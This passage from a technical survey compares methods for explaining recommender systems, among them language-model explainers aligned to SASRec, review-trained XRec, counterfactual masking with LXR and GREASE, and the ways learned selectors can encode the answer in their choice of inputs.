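The answers in this task come from the user's purchases, not from the recommender. They are the titles the user bought and summaries that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote from those titles. If the explainer later describes a user as a fan of role-playing games, it may be using words it learned from GPT-4, which never had access to the recommender. The description could still accurately reflect what the vector encodes, but history reconstruction involves no scores, so the explainer can't learn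 from it which tastes a recommendation depended on.

Hybrid alignment uses all six tasks, with questions that contain titles only, vectors only, or both. A user vector loses some of the information in the user's history, and the titles restore it.

### How closely the explainers match

The recommender in the experiments was SASRec, the sequential model with self-attention. The explainer was Vicuna-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Lei and colleagues tuned it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They used Amazon data on video games and on films and television, and data from Steam, an online games shop. To keep costs down, they kept only popular items and a random subset of users, which left 3,901 users and 1,864 items for Video Games and even fewer for the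 other two datasets. SASRec used at most 9 to 16 items from each user's history.

The metric for next-item retrieval was the hit ratio at 5, the share of test cases in which the recommender's first choice is among the explainer's first five. A title counts only if it matches exactly. The metric for the yes-or-no task was accuracy. One comparison model was a second SASRec, distilled from the first with the KL loss over the whole catalogue. Another was GPT-4 with two solved examples in its prompt and no further training.

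| Model | Hit ratio, Video Games | Hit ratio, Movies & TV | Hit ratio, Steam | Yes/no accuracy, Video Games | Yes/no accuracy, Movies & TV | Yes/no accuracy, Steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, two examples | 0.1105 | 0.0886 | 0.3008 | 0.6338 | 0.5964 | 0.5886 |
| Distilled SASRec | 0.6736 | 0.6217 | 0.9751 | 0.7768 | 0.6541 | 0.8914 |
| Behaviour alignment | 0.7460 | 0.8106 | 0.9310 | 0.8365 | 0.7818 | 0.9554 |
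| Intention alignment | 0.8436 | 0.9039 | 0.9615 | 0.9385 | 0.8396 | 0.9904 |
| Hybrid alignment | 0.8057 | 0.8773 | 0.9358 | 0.9189 | 0.8109 | 0.9815 |

GPT-4 was far more capable than Vicuna, but its hit ratio on Video Games was only 0.11, compared with 0.75 for behaviour alignment. Knowing which games tend to appeal to the same people isn't enough to predict this recommender's outputs. The fine-tuned explainers learned a good deal about those outputs that general knowledge couldn't supply.

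Intention alignment has the best figures of the three versions, but it has a big advantage over the distilled SASRec because it receives the recommender's user vector. The recommender scores each item by the similarity between the user vector and the item vector, so the user vector determines which item comes first. The explainer has to learn which titles go with which vectors. In the yes-or-no task it receives both vectors, which are enough to calculate the score exactly, so its 0.9385 mostly measures how well a language model can learn to approximate that calculation.

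Behaviour alignment is a fairer comparison for the distilled SASRec, since both use only the history. The language model has a higher hit ratio than the distilled SASRec on Video Games and Movies & TV, but a lower one on Steam. The language model does better on the yes-or-no task on all three datasets, but the KL loss does little to train a student for that task. The loss gives very little weight to items the recommender scores low, and all the "no" answers come from those items. It also stays the same if every score for a user rises by the same amount, so the student doesn't need to learn where the recommender's scores lie relative to a fixed threshold.

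The language models did less well on ranking, measured by nDCG over five items, where a random order already scores about 0.61. The distilled SASRec scored 0.8759 on Video Games, ahead of hybrid alignment (0.8458) and behaviour alignment (0.7521), and it also came first on Steam. On Movies & TV, behaviour alignment scored 0.7033, slightly below the 0.7044 from sorting the five items by popularity. So the behaviour-aligned model usually found the recommender's first choice on Movies & TV but had learned little about how the recommender ordered the rest of the catalogue.

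Lei and colleagues conclude that hybrid alignment is the best version overall, except at retrieval and the yes-or-no task on some datasets. Their figures are a bit less favourable, because hybrid alignment also ranks items less well than intention alignment on Movies & TV (0.7638 against 0.8290) and very slightly less well on Steam. Lei and colleagues suggest that when the model has both titles and vectors, it may rely too much on the titles and too little on the vectors. The main argument for the hybrid version is the quality of its prose, which raters scored highest of the three.

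All these tests use people who were also in the explainer's training data. Lei and colleagues held out each user's last item and trained on the earlier part of the same histories. If a recommender often keeps the same first choice after one more purchase, an explainer could do well by repeating the answer it learned for the shorter history. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that only repeats those answers, which would show how much of the hit ratio comes from repetition.

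### Missing borderline cases

The yes-or-no test leaves out the hard cases. Lei and colleagues take "yes" items from the top 20% of the recommender's scores and "no" items from the bottom 50%, and drop the 30% in between from both training and testing. They sample one item of each kind per user, so a random guess is right half the time.

For a catalogue of 1,864 items, the top 20% is about 370 items, and the test would label all of them "yes". An explainer could therefore get every answer right without being able to tell the tenth item from the three-hundredth, even though a shop that shows ten items has to choose them from those 370. An item just below the top 20% has no label, though a customer or an auditor may well ask why it narrowly missed out.

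Ranking five random items has a similar weakness. Fewer than 3% of such lists would contain any of a user's ten highest-scoring items, so the test measures almost nothing about the order of items on the screen. Retrieval is the only one of the three tests that focuses on the top of the list.

History reconstruction gave much lower figures. On Video Games, the explainer recovered about 12% of the titles in a user's history after intention alignment and 13% after hybrid alignment. Those histories average about eight items, so it recovered roughly one title per user. On Movies & TV the figures were 12% and 15%, and on Steam about 7% for both. Requiring exact matches may make these figures slightly too low. *RecAI* (Lian, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolkit by several of the same researchers that includes RecExplainer. It uses looser matching to evaluate generated recommendations, because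 language models sometimes get the punctuation of a name wrong. But punctuation errors probably don't account for most of the missing titles.

Steam had the lowest recovery, although all three explainers matched the recommender's first choice most often there. These results are compatible because SASRec's user vector needs to keep only what helps predict the next item. Two customers with different purchases can end up with nearly the same vector and the same recommendations. The unrecovered titles may therefore no longer affect the score.

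The low recovery limits what intention alignment can explain. An explanation that names past purchases needs their titles, and the vector mostly doesn't supply them. Lei and colleagues found that the intention-alignment version sometimes invented purchases. The hybrid explainer has the titles in its prompt, which prevents many such errors, but a title in its explanation may then come from the prompt and be unrelated to anything the recommender computed.

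### Learning explanations from reviews

*XRec* (Ma, Ren and Huang, 2024) also feeds embeddings to a language model, but trains the system on finished explanations. The embeddings come from LightGCN, a network that builds each user's vector by repeatedly averaging the vectors of the items they interacted with, and each item's vector from those of its users. An adapter converts these 64-entry vectors into inputs for the language model, LLaMA2-7B. The adapter combines eight linear projections, and a small network sets the weight of each. Ma and colleagues train only the adapter and keep the language model frozen.

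They also worried that a single token for a user would have too little influence in a long prompt, and Lei and colleagues suspected a similar problem with the hybrid explainer. So they add the converted vector $a_i$ at the reserved position in every layer of the language model. Each layer adds $W a_i$ to the queries, keys and values from which it computes attention.

XRec differs most from RecExplainer in its training targets. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a user's review of an item and asked it to explain in at most 50 words why the user would enjoy the item. In their example, a restaurant review mentions good food, good drinks and slow service at the start. The target praises the food, drinks and atmosphere but leaves out the slow service. XRec learns to write such explanations from the user's and item's vectors and short written profiles of both.

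The customer wrote that review after visiting the restaurant, so no recommender could have used it to make the recommendation. The review may explain why the customer liked the restaurant, but not why a system recommended it. *FIRE*, a 2025 paper on faithful explanations, makes the same objection to treating reviews as explanations in general. It points out that reviews are subjective and often emotional, and that text in their style need not reflect how the model made its decision. One of its examples is a generated explanation that reads only "this is a great movie".

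Mishra, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "XRec"*, reran the system and consider its biggest limitation to be that it is completely independent of the recommender it is supposed to explain. They expect this to matter most for unusual recommendations, which are often the ones users most want explained. XRec isn't trained to explain LightGCN's scores either, even though LightGCN is itself a recommender that scores items by an inner product. The loss for training the adapter only compares generated words with target words. LightGCN could rank a restaurant last for a user, and XRec would still learn to explain why the user would enjoy it, provided the user had written a review.

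XRec's reported success is also measured by how closely its explanations resemble those texts. On Amazon books, it scored 82.57 on a similarity measure computed with GPT-3.5, compared with 78.77 for the best earlier system. Mishra and colleagues had to use a different language model for that measure, so their scores aren't comparable. On the other measures, XRec didn't consistently beat the older systems. For example, on one measure of word-level similarity for Amazon books, an older model called PETER scored 0.4279, while XRec scored 0.4193 in the original result and 0.3959 in the rerun.

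### Explaining an item without the recommender's scores

LLMXRec drops the embeddings as well. In *Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models for Explainable Recommendations*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2023) first train any recommender and take its top item for a user. They then put the user's history, some personal details and the item's title into a prompt and ask LLaMA, a language model, to explain the recommendation. They tune LLaMA with LoRA on 240 examples. Some are explanations that people checked, and others train it to infer facts such as a user's occupation or a game's price.

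The explainer's prompt contains no information about the recommender except the item it recommended, so two recommenders that work differently but suggest the same film to the same person produce the same prompt. Luo and colleagues tested LLMXRec with three recommenders and used another tuned LLaMA to judge its explanations against those of four other language models. On MovieLens, LLMXRec won 87% of comparisons when the recommender was matrix factorisation, 90% when it was SASRec and 87% when it was LightGCN. On the other two datasets, it won about 99% with each recommender. As measured by this judge, the quality of the explanations depended very little on the recommender.

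The personal details in the prompt cause a more obvious problem. For MovieLens, these are the user's age, gender and occupation, but Luo and colleagues trained their recommenders only on records of which users interacted with which items. An explanation that a film suits the user as a 24-year-old student refers to facts the recommender never received. Yet explanations written with these details won 85.1% of the judge's comparisons against explanations written without them, even though they were more likely to be unfaithful.

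DRE (Data-level Recommendation Explanation), a method from Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), involves no training. They criticise methods that align a language model with a recommender's internal vectors, arguing that changing the two models to fit each other can harm both, and that even after training the explainer may predict a different item from the one it has to explain. RecExplainer keeps its recommender frozen, so fine-tuning could harm only the language model. But its explainer does sometimes predict a different item. On Video Games, the recommender's first choice was missing from the hybrid explainer's top five in about one case in five.

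DRE avoids the mismatch by putting the recommended item in the prompt. A language model first summarises the item's description and other customers' reviews of it. It then searches the descriptions and reviews of each of the user's past purchases for similarities to the recommended item. Given a final prompt, it turns these notes into an explanation. Gao and colleagues call this "data-level alignment", because the explainer and the recommender share inputs and outputs.

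The second step looks for similarities, and any two products usually have some. In the camping example, DRE would link the stove to the tent and would probably leave out the phone charger, which was the real reason for the recommendation. The procedure could not correct this because it never uses the recommender's scores or runs the recommender on a different history.

Gao and colleagues report that, on 100 home and kitchen products, DRE's explanations mentioned 77% of the points that users later raised in their own reviews, compared with 61% for RecExplainer and 70% for an ordinary ChatGPT prompt with the same information. So a language model given no information about the recommender beyond its choice did better on this measure than one trained to imitate it. This makes sense because the test measures what customers care about. The result is a good reason to use DRE on a product page, but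 it gives no reason to think that DRE describes the recommender more accurately.

### Using the recommender's score as a reward

Several later systems use the recommender's output in training as a reward for the explanation. Yu, Zhang and Chen (2024) introduced an early example, ExpCTR, in *Explainable CTR Prediction via LLM Reasoning*. They object that in RecExplainer and similar systems, information flows only from the recommender to the explainer, so nothing checks whether the explanation reflects how the recommender decided. In ExpCTR, the language model writes its explanation first, and a model that predicts clicks then takes that text as one of its inputs.

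Two rewards train the language model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. The first reward comes from users' actual behaviour. A language model reads only the explanation and estimates the probability $s$ that the user will like the item. With $y = 1$ if the user did like it and $y = 0$ if not, the reward is, before scaling,

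$$R = 1 - |y - s|.$$

If an explanation leads the reader to assign a probability of 0.9 to a book the user liked, it receives a reward of 0.9. But the prompt asks for a prediction and a reason in the same sentence, so "the customer will love this book" can get a high reward with almost any reason attached. The second reward depends on how much the explanation contributes to the click model's prediction. Yu and colleagues alternate between training the language model and retraining the click model on the new explanations.

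This has an advantage over imitation because the text can affect the score instead of only following it. But the click model also uses item and user IDs, so the text may not be the main reason for its prediction. The model may also respond to features of the text that a reader wouldn't notice. As with joint training of a path model, the result is a new recommender, so ExpCTR can't explain one that a company has already deployed.

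*Towards Comprehensible Recommendation with Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) trains a language model while keeping the recommender frozen. For each interaction, the language model writes several candidate reasons. The recommender scores each one as an addition to the item's list of reasons, and the language model learns from these scores. Like RecExplainer, this method trains on a fixed recommender's outputs, but it requires a recommender that accepts written reasons as input, because adding a reason wouldn't change the output of one that uses only IDs. The reward also favours reasons that are useful to the recommender, which may not be the reasons for its earlier scores.

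In *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) present RecPIE, which trains both a language model and a recommender. They reward the language model for explanations that improve the recommender's predictions, and train the recommender to use those explanations. They report predictions 1.7% to 3.6% more accurate than those of the best existing systems, with the largest gains for people with niche tastes and short histories. This shows that the explanations carry useful information about users, but an explanation can be useful in this way and still leave out most of what determined the final score.

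*Shielded RecRL* (2026), by contrast, prevents the explainer's training from changing the recommender, so the deployed system stays as it was, which an auditor needs. It trains the explainer with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards text that people prefer. But readers can seldom check whether an explanation is faithful, so training on their preferences mostly makes explanations more plausible.

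*CALMRec* (2026) doesn't train the language model at all and instead restricts what it may cite. For each piece of evidence *e* in a user's history $h_t$, the system deletes the evidence and measures how far the score *F* of the recommended item *i* falls:

$$\Delta_e(i) = F(h_t, i) - F(h_t^{\setminus e}, i).$$

The prompt includes only evidence whose removal lowers the score by more than a set amount, and the language model has to cite that evidence. If deleting everything an explanation cites doesn't lower the score, the system rejects the explanation or shows a general description of the item instead. In the camping stove example, the tent would fail this check and the charger would pass. The language model would then have to explain what a phone charger has to do with a stove, and it could cite the charger correctly but invent the connection.

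## Networks trained to score which past interactions mattered

CALMRec tests each piece of evidence by deleting it and running the recommender again, so every explanation takes many runs. A network can instead learn from thousands of histories to predict which purchases matter. *A Counterfactual Framework for Learning and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Barkan, Bogina and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, LXR (Learning to eXplain Recommendations), and *LXR* (Gurevitch, Bogina and colleagues, 2025) is the later journal version. LXR's network takes a user's history and one recommended item, and outputs a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each past interaction. It makes no recommendations of its own, so it isn't a surrogate. During training, the frozen recommender *f* does all the scoring.

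### How LXR learns a mask

LXR represents a user's history as a vector *x* with one entry per item in the catalogue, 1 if the user interacted with the item and 0 if not. The vector doesn't record order, so it would need changes to suit a sequential recommender such as SASRec. Multiplying *x* by the mask *m*, entry by entry, keeps the highly weighted interactions and shrinks the others. Multiplying it by 1 − *m* does the opposite.

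Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026), in *Why This, Not That?*, write out loss terms modelled on LXR's. For a single recommended item *y*, they come to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_1 \log f(x \odot m,\, y) \;+\; \lambda_2 \log f(x \odot (1-m),\, y) \;+\; \lambda_3 \sum_j m_j .$$

The first term is small when the recommender still gives *y* a high score on the kept interactions. The second is small when the recommender gives *y* a low score after those interactions are removed. The third is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total weight in the mask and so discourages long explanations. The three λs set how much each term counts. The recommender's own scores supply the training signal, so no one has to label explanations.

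The first term alone can miss interactions that mattered. Suppose a customer bought two phone chargers, and either one would be enough to get the camping stove recommended. A mask that keeps only one charger satisfies the first term, but the stove would still score high on the remaining history because it contains the other charger. The second term therefore pushes the mask to include both.

One training step on a five-item history shows how the mask changes. Suppose the recommender scores the stove as σ(*s* − 2), where σ is the logistic function and *s* is the sum of a fixed effect for each purchase. The effects are 3 for the phone charger, 0.5 for the tent, 0.3 for the sleeping bag, 0.2 for the kettle and 0 for a novel, so the stove scores σ(2) = 0.88 on the full history. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be 1 and λ₃ be 0.1, and suppose the untrained explainer gives every purchase a mask value of 0.5. The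 kept and removed histories are then identical, the stove scores 0.5 on both, and the loss is 0.69 − 0.69 + 0.25 = 0.25.

The slope of the loss for a mask value is how fast the loss changes as that value rises. Each mask value moves against its slope in a step of size 0.1.

| Purchase | Effect on *s* | Slope of the loss | Mask before | Mask after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charger | 3.0 | −2.9 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
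| Tent | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Sleeping bag | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Kettle | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Novel | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The stove now scores 0.71 on the kept history and 0.29 on the removed history, and the loss falls to −0.61. Actual training changes a single user's mask less directly, because the slopes pass back through the mask to update the explainer's weights, and each update averages over many users.

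In this example, the slopes stay the same however the mask changes, so if the mask could move freely, every purchase with an effect above 0.1 would eventually reach 1. The kettle would end up with the same value as the charger. With λ₃ at 0.6, only the charger would stay in the mask. Mask values are therefore not shares of the score, and the number of purchases in an explanation depends partly on a setting the developers chose. In *From Top-1 to Top-K*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) reproduced LXR's strong results in removal tests and credited its concentrated masks to the L1 penalty. When they listed every item with a mask value above 0.5, the lists averaged about 11 films on MovieLens 1M.

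### Access and speed

Computing the slopes requires gradients from the recommender, so an outside auditor who sees only its scores can't train LXR. Barkan and colleagues call LXR model-agnostic, meaning that it works with any differentiable recommender.

The recommender also has to take the history as an input, which plain matrix factorisation doesn't. Varasteh and colleagues therefore used a version that computes the user's vector from the history through a projection matrix.

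Once trained, the explainer produces a mask in a single pass through a small network, without running the recommender. Methods that search for the right deletions are slower because they have to try many for each user. The explainer avoids this search through amortisation: most of the computation happens once, during training, and the trained network can then produce masks for users who were not in the training data. Each mask is therefore a prediction of how the recommender would respond to deletions, and it can be wrong. A developer can easily check a mask by deleting the purchases it identifies and running *f* again. If the company retrains its recommender, the explainer needs retraining too.

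### Why one item ranked above another

Varasteh and colleagues extended LXR to explain why one film was ranked above another, such as *Alien* above *Braveheart*, by looking for the films in a user's history whose removal would reverse the order. A mask for *Alien* alone doesn't explain the ranking, because a past film can support both recommendations equally and have no effect on their order.

Their simplest version, CLXR-score, needs no further training. It runs LXR once for the higher item and once for the lower, and combines the two masks as

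$$m = m_{\text{higher}} \odot (1 - m_{\text{lower}}).$$

A past film with mask values of 0.9 for *Alien* and 0.8 for *Braveheart* scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18. A film with values of 0.6 and 0.1 scores 0.6 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.54, so it counts as a better reason for the ranking even though its mask value for *Alien* is lower.

CLXR-joint uses the same formula but trains the network for the comparison. It adds a term that rewards a wide gap between the two items' scores on the masked history,

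$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cmp}} = -\log\bigl(f(x \odot m,\, y_{\text{higher}}) - f(x \odot m,\, y_{\text{lower}})\bigr),$$

alongside the kept, removed and sparsity terms from before. The logarithm has no value if masking reverses the order. A third version, CLXR-tdlr, avoids the logarithm by dividing the gap by the difference between the recommender's first and tenth scores, and it outputs the combined mask directly.

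To test these explainers, Varasteh and colleagues paired each user's top item with a random one from second to tenth place. They then removed past items in order of their mask values, a tenth of the history at a time, until the pair swapped places. For a matrix-factorisation recommender on MovieLens 1M, CLXR-joint's ordering reversed the pair for 80% of users, after removing 24 films on average. Ordinary LXR's ordering reversed it for 72% after 33 films, and CLXR-score's for 65% after 31. Training for the comparison helped, but on Pinterest data ACCENT, an older method that estimates each past action's influence on the recommender, did better than CLXR-joint for one of the two recommenders.

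A list of 24 films is still too long to be a good explanation. The published example needs only three: removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from an invented user's history makes the recommender rank *Braveheart* above *Alien*. The explainer gave *Apollo 13* and *Mission to Mars* much lower mask values, so it didn't simply pick out all the science fiction.

Many of the reversals depend on popular items. When Varasteh and colleagues trained CLXR-joint without the most popular 15% of items, coverage for matrix factorisation fell from 81% to 56% on MovieLens and from 87% to 24% on Yahoo's music data. Telling someone that their recommendations would differ if they hadn't liked *Titanic* may be true of the recommender, but it isn't very informative. Some pairs may have no reversal. If a recommender strongly favours blockbusters, probably no change to a user's history would put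 the art film *A Taste of Cherry* above *Barbie*.

### A surrogate for recommenders that use the whole graph

LXR's mask covers only the user's own history. In graph-based recommenders such as LightGCN, other users' purchases can also affect the recommendation. *GREASE* (Chen, Silvestri and colleagues, 2022) masks links in the graph that connects users to the items they bought, so an explanation can include other people's interactions.

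For each user and recommended item, GREASE trains a surrogate on the part of the graph within a few links of either, without using the recommender's gradients. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs*, a 2023 survey, describes the surrogate as another graph network, trained to minimise the squared error between its vectors and the recommender's. Chen and colleagues describe GREASE as needing only the recommender's output predictions, but a surrogate trained to match the recommender's vectors needs access to those vectors too.

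GREASE then optimises two masks against the surrogate. The factual mask looks for links that are enough to keep the item in the user's top *k*. The counterfactual mask looks for links whose removal would push it out, and minimises

$$\hat{y}_{ui}\,\max\bigl(0,\; \hat{y}_{ui} - \hat{y}_{\min} + 0.05\bigr) + \beta\,\lVert A \odot P - A \rVert_1 .$$

Here $\hat{y}_{ui}$ is the item's score, $\hat{y}_{\min}$ is the lowest score in the top *k*, *A* records which links exist and *P* is the mask. Once the item's score falls 0.05 below $\hat{y}_{\min}$, the first term is zero and only the penalty for deleting links remains. LXR's removal term has no such cutoff, because its logarithm keeps falling as the score approaches zero.

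The factual loss reverses the sign of the first term but keeps the same penalty. As written, that penalty grows with every link the explanation leaves out, so it favours keeping most of the neighbourhood over finding a small sufficient set.

The links GREASE finds may also change the surrogate's recommendations without changing the recommender's. A surrogate can reproduce the vectors of the intact graph but respond differently from the recommender once links are missing. Nguyen and colleagues tested GREASE's counterfactual explanations with LightGCN. On sparse Amazon fashion data, the explanations removed the item from the top three 85% of the time by deleting about five links. On the much denser MovieLens and Yahoo graphs, GREASE had the lowest success rate of the methods they could run, possibly because large, dense neighbourhoods are harder for a surrogate to copy.

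### When the choice of inputs gives away the answer

Other learned explainers consist of two networks trained together. A selector sees the whole input and chooses which parts to show, and a predictor predicts the outcome from those parts alone. If the predictor does well, the shown parts look like good reasons. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a serious fault in this design. Because the selector sees the whole input, it can work out the outcome itself and pass it to the predictor through its choice of what to show.

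Suppose a film service has users who have each rated two films, A and B, and its recommender suggests film C whenever the two ratings match. All four combinations are equally common. A selector that may show only one rating can follow this rule:

| Rating of A | Rating of B | Is C recommended? | What the selector shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | Liked | Yes | A: liked |
| Disliked | Disliked | Yes | A: disliked |
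| Liked | Disliked | No | B: disliked |
| Disliked | Liked | No | B: liked |

The predictor learns to output yes whenever it receives a rating of A and no whenever it receives a rating of B. It is always right, even though one rating alone gives no information about the recommendation. The resulting explanations omit the requirement that the two ratings match. A user who liked both films would read that the service suggested C because they liked A, while a user who disliked both would read that it suggested C because they disliked A.

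Jethani and colleagues prove that encoding the answer in the choice of input is the best solution under the usual training objective when the inputs determine the answer exactly and there are at least as many inputs as possible answers. The objective penalises each extra input shown, so the optimal selector shows at most one. They also found this encoding in practice. When they trained L2X, a well-known selector method, to pick a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, its predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. The information was in the pixels' positions, since many of those pixels could not identify a digit by their brightness.

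A related fault affects inputs that determine which other inputs matter. Suppose a recommender uses toy purchases for customers who have bought nappies and film purchases for everyone else. The selector can select toys for the first group and films for the second, and the predictor can infer from the selection whether the customer bought nappies. The explanation then leaves out the purchase that determined how the recommender treated the customer. On artificial data with an input of this kind, L2X included that input in only 24% to 62% of explanations, depending on the dataset, although it was relevant every time.

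*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a precise definition that covers both faults. An explanation encodes the answer if knowing that the selector chose to show certain values helps you predict the answer better than the values alone. In the film example, a user who liked A has a 50% chance of being recommended C, but the chance is 100% among users for whom the selector chose to show that they liked A.

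### Predictors that can't learn the code

To stop the selector from signalling the answer through its choice of inputs, Jethani and colleagues train the predictor separately. Their method, REAL-X, hides inputs at random during this training, so the predictor can learn only from the values it sees. The selector then has to choose inputs that are useful to this predictor. They use the same idea in a test, EVAL-X, in which a separately trained model tries to predict the answer from a finished explanation. Under this test, accuracy on digits fell from 96.0% to 11.4% for L2X, roughly what guessing would achieve, and from 93.8% to 86.7% for REAL-X. REAL-X also included the deciding input in every explanation on the artificial data, and two radiologists ranked its explanations of chest X-rays well above those of three other methods.

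Either can be used for a recommender only if its training targets are the recommender's outputs, not what users went on to buy. Puli and colleagues point out that researchers often blur the distinction between explaining a model and explaining the data.

Random hiding also has limits. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes ten-word explanations of film reviews that were deliberately built to encode the verdict and still reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, high enough to escape detection. Puli and colleagues prove that the best possible explanation under EVAL-X never encodes, but this guarantee fails when the explanation has to be short, which matters for recommenders because users generally want short explanations. In the nappies example, a selector that may show only one purchase still leaves out the nappies, because toys or films predict more than nappies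 do. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to a single input, it made this kind of omission in at least 80% of cases on simulated data and in every case on images of cats and dogs.

Their remedy, a score called STRIPE-X, is the EVAL-X score minus a penalty for how much the choice of inputs reveals beyond the inputs' values. With a large penalty, it ranked all the known encoding explanations in their experiments below the non-encoding ones. But both parts of the score rely on trained models, so errors in those models can still distort it.

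Another approach limits the selector's input. SUWR, the method in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024), picks inputs one after another without access to the full set, so it can't use a hidden rating to decide which rating to show.

### Unnatural histories and a frozen recommender

LXR doesn't train a predictor. The recommender's weights stay fixed, so it can't learn that a rating of A means yes and a rating of B means no. The recommender also still needs the nappies in the history to process a parent's purchases correctly, so training favours a mask that keeps the nappies.

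But Jethani and colleagues warn that a frozen model may behave unpredictably on masked inputs, because they may look nothing like those it trained on. In the two-film example, suppose every user in the recommender's training data had rated both films. When LXR hides one rating, the recommender gets a kind of history it has never seen. It might happen to score C at 0.9 for anyone with only a rating of A and at 0.1 for anyone with only a rating of B. For a user who liked both films, a mask that keeps A and removes B would then do very well on both main terms of the loss. The explanation would name only A, although the recommender would drop C if the user had disliked B. The explanation would also pass a removal test, because the test uses the same unnatural histories.

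Training can lead the explainer to such accidents, because it follows the recommender's gradients towards whatever mask has the largest effect. Adversarial attacks search in much the same way for an input that makes a model fail, and CLXR-tdlr takes its loss from research on these attacks.

Deleting purchases from a customer's history usually distorts the input less than blacking out parts of an image. Many customers own a charger but no tent, and a recommender trained on many such histories will respond to them meaningfully. Distortion is more likely when deletion leaves only three of a hundred films, or removes one of two products that almost always sell together.

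Fractional mask values create inputs that no real customer has, since each purchase is recorded as 0 or 1. Suppose a purchase with input value *v* adds max(0, *v*) − 5 max(0, *v* − 0.8) to the logarithm of an item's score, a function that a neural network can easily compute. It equals zero at 0 and at 1, so the purchase never affects a real recommendation, but it equals 0.8 at 0.8 and 0.2 at 0.2. The explainer can therefore reduce its loss by giving this irrelevant purchase a high mask value. Setting the mask to 0.8 improves the first term of the loss by 0.8, worsens the second by only 0.2, and adds an L1 penalty of 0.08 if λ₃ is 0.1.

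Deleting that purchase entirely would expose this error. Both Varasteh and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues tested their explainers by deleting interactions entirely, and LXR did well, so fractional effects probably don't dominate its masks. These effects could still add irrelevant purchases to an explanation. C2Explainer, one of the graph methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested, addresses this with a straight-through estimator, which gives the model mask values rounded to 0 or 1 but computes the slopes for training as if they had not been rounded. LXR could do the same without any change to the recommender.

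Rounding doesn't help with the two films, because the problem there is the missing rating itself. One could instead apply the idea behind REAL-X and train a stand-in for the recommender on randomly shortened histories, with the recommender's scores on the full histories as targets. Given only a rating of A, the stand-in would learn to give C a 50% chance, so the mask would have to keep both ratings. But the explainer would then learn from the stand-in, and it is again uncertain whether the stand-in behaves like *f*. The stand-in would also be hard to train, because a history of 20 purchases has over a million possible subsets.

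In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) replace hidden values with random draws from the data instead of leaving them empty, so that a predictor can't easily distinguish them from genuine values. They designed the method for selectors and predictors that train together, but it would also give a frozen recommender fewer strange inputs. In the two-film example, a random rating of B would replace the hidden one, and the recommender would suggest C half the time.

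For purchase histories, the benefit depends on how the replacement values are drawn. Ellinson and colleagues draw each value separately. If 1% of customers own a tent, the replacement for a hidden tent is "no tent" 99 times out of 100, which is practically the same as deleting it. Ellinson and colleagues note that only draws that take account of the values still visible guarantee that no information leaks, and that these are hard to produce. The autoencoder that Xu and colleagues used to generate altered histories is a step in that direction, since it learns which items typically occur together.

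## Why matching outputs does not identify the mechanism

Suppose a film service recommends a certain thriller to exactly those users who have watched films that other people often watch along with it. Call this condition C. An explainer trained on the service's records predicts the recommendation for exactly those users who have watched other thrillers, condition G. In this invented example, the log covers 1,000 users:

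| Users | Watched co-watched films (C) | Watched other thrillers (G) | Recommender | Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 475 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 475 | No | No | No | No |
| 25 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 25 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The explainer's output matches the recommender's for 950 of 1,000 users, or 95%. Its explanation, "because you watch thrillers", also looks right for 475 of the 500 users who get the recommendation.

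If we delete the co-watched films from the histories of the 475 users who meet both conditions, but leave each user at least one other thriller, the recommender stops recommending the film to any of them. The explainer still predicts the recommendation for all 475, so agreement within this group falls from 100% to zero.

More training won't help if the explainer can use only genres. The recommender suggests the film to 475 of the 500 users who have watched other thrillers and to 25 of the 500 who haven't, so the best prediction is "yes" for the first group and "no" for the second. No rule based on the film's genre can be more than 95% accurate, and information about other genres would help only if it were correlated with C.

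An explainer that could express C would reach 100%, but its whole advantage comes from the 50 users who meet just one condition. A developer who checks 20 users at random has a better than one-in-three chance of finding none of them. If the log contained no such users, both rules would match it perfectly, and more users of the same kind would not help to choose between them. The training loss adds up disagreements over the logged histories *D*,

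$$\sum_{x \in D} \ell\bigl(f(x),\, g(x)\bigr),$$

so it is zero for every explainer that matches *f* on *D*, whatever that explainer would predict for other histories. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination: the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. Whoever picks among surrogates that match the recommender equally well can pick a flattering one.

### Cues that occur together

The same thing happens in real distillation experiments. Wu, Lubana and colleagues point out in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* that two models can give the same outputs on a dataset while relying on different mechanisms. They therefore count knowledge as transferred only if the student and teacher also agree on counterfactual data, in which the researchers change one cue and leave the rest alone. Deleting the co-watched films is one such change.

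Their test images had up to three cues to the right label: a small photograph, a picture of a piece of clothing beside it, and the position of a patch of random pixels. Students trained to match the teacher's outputs relied mainly on the simplest cue available, which was often the patch. Some students also learned to use the clothing when the teacher had not, because the clothing was correlated with the patch in the distillation images. In the same way, an explainer can learn to use a cue that the recommender doesn't use.

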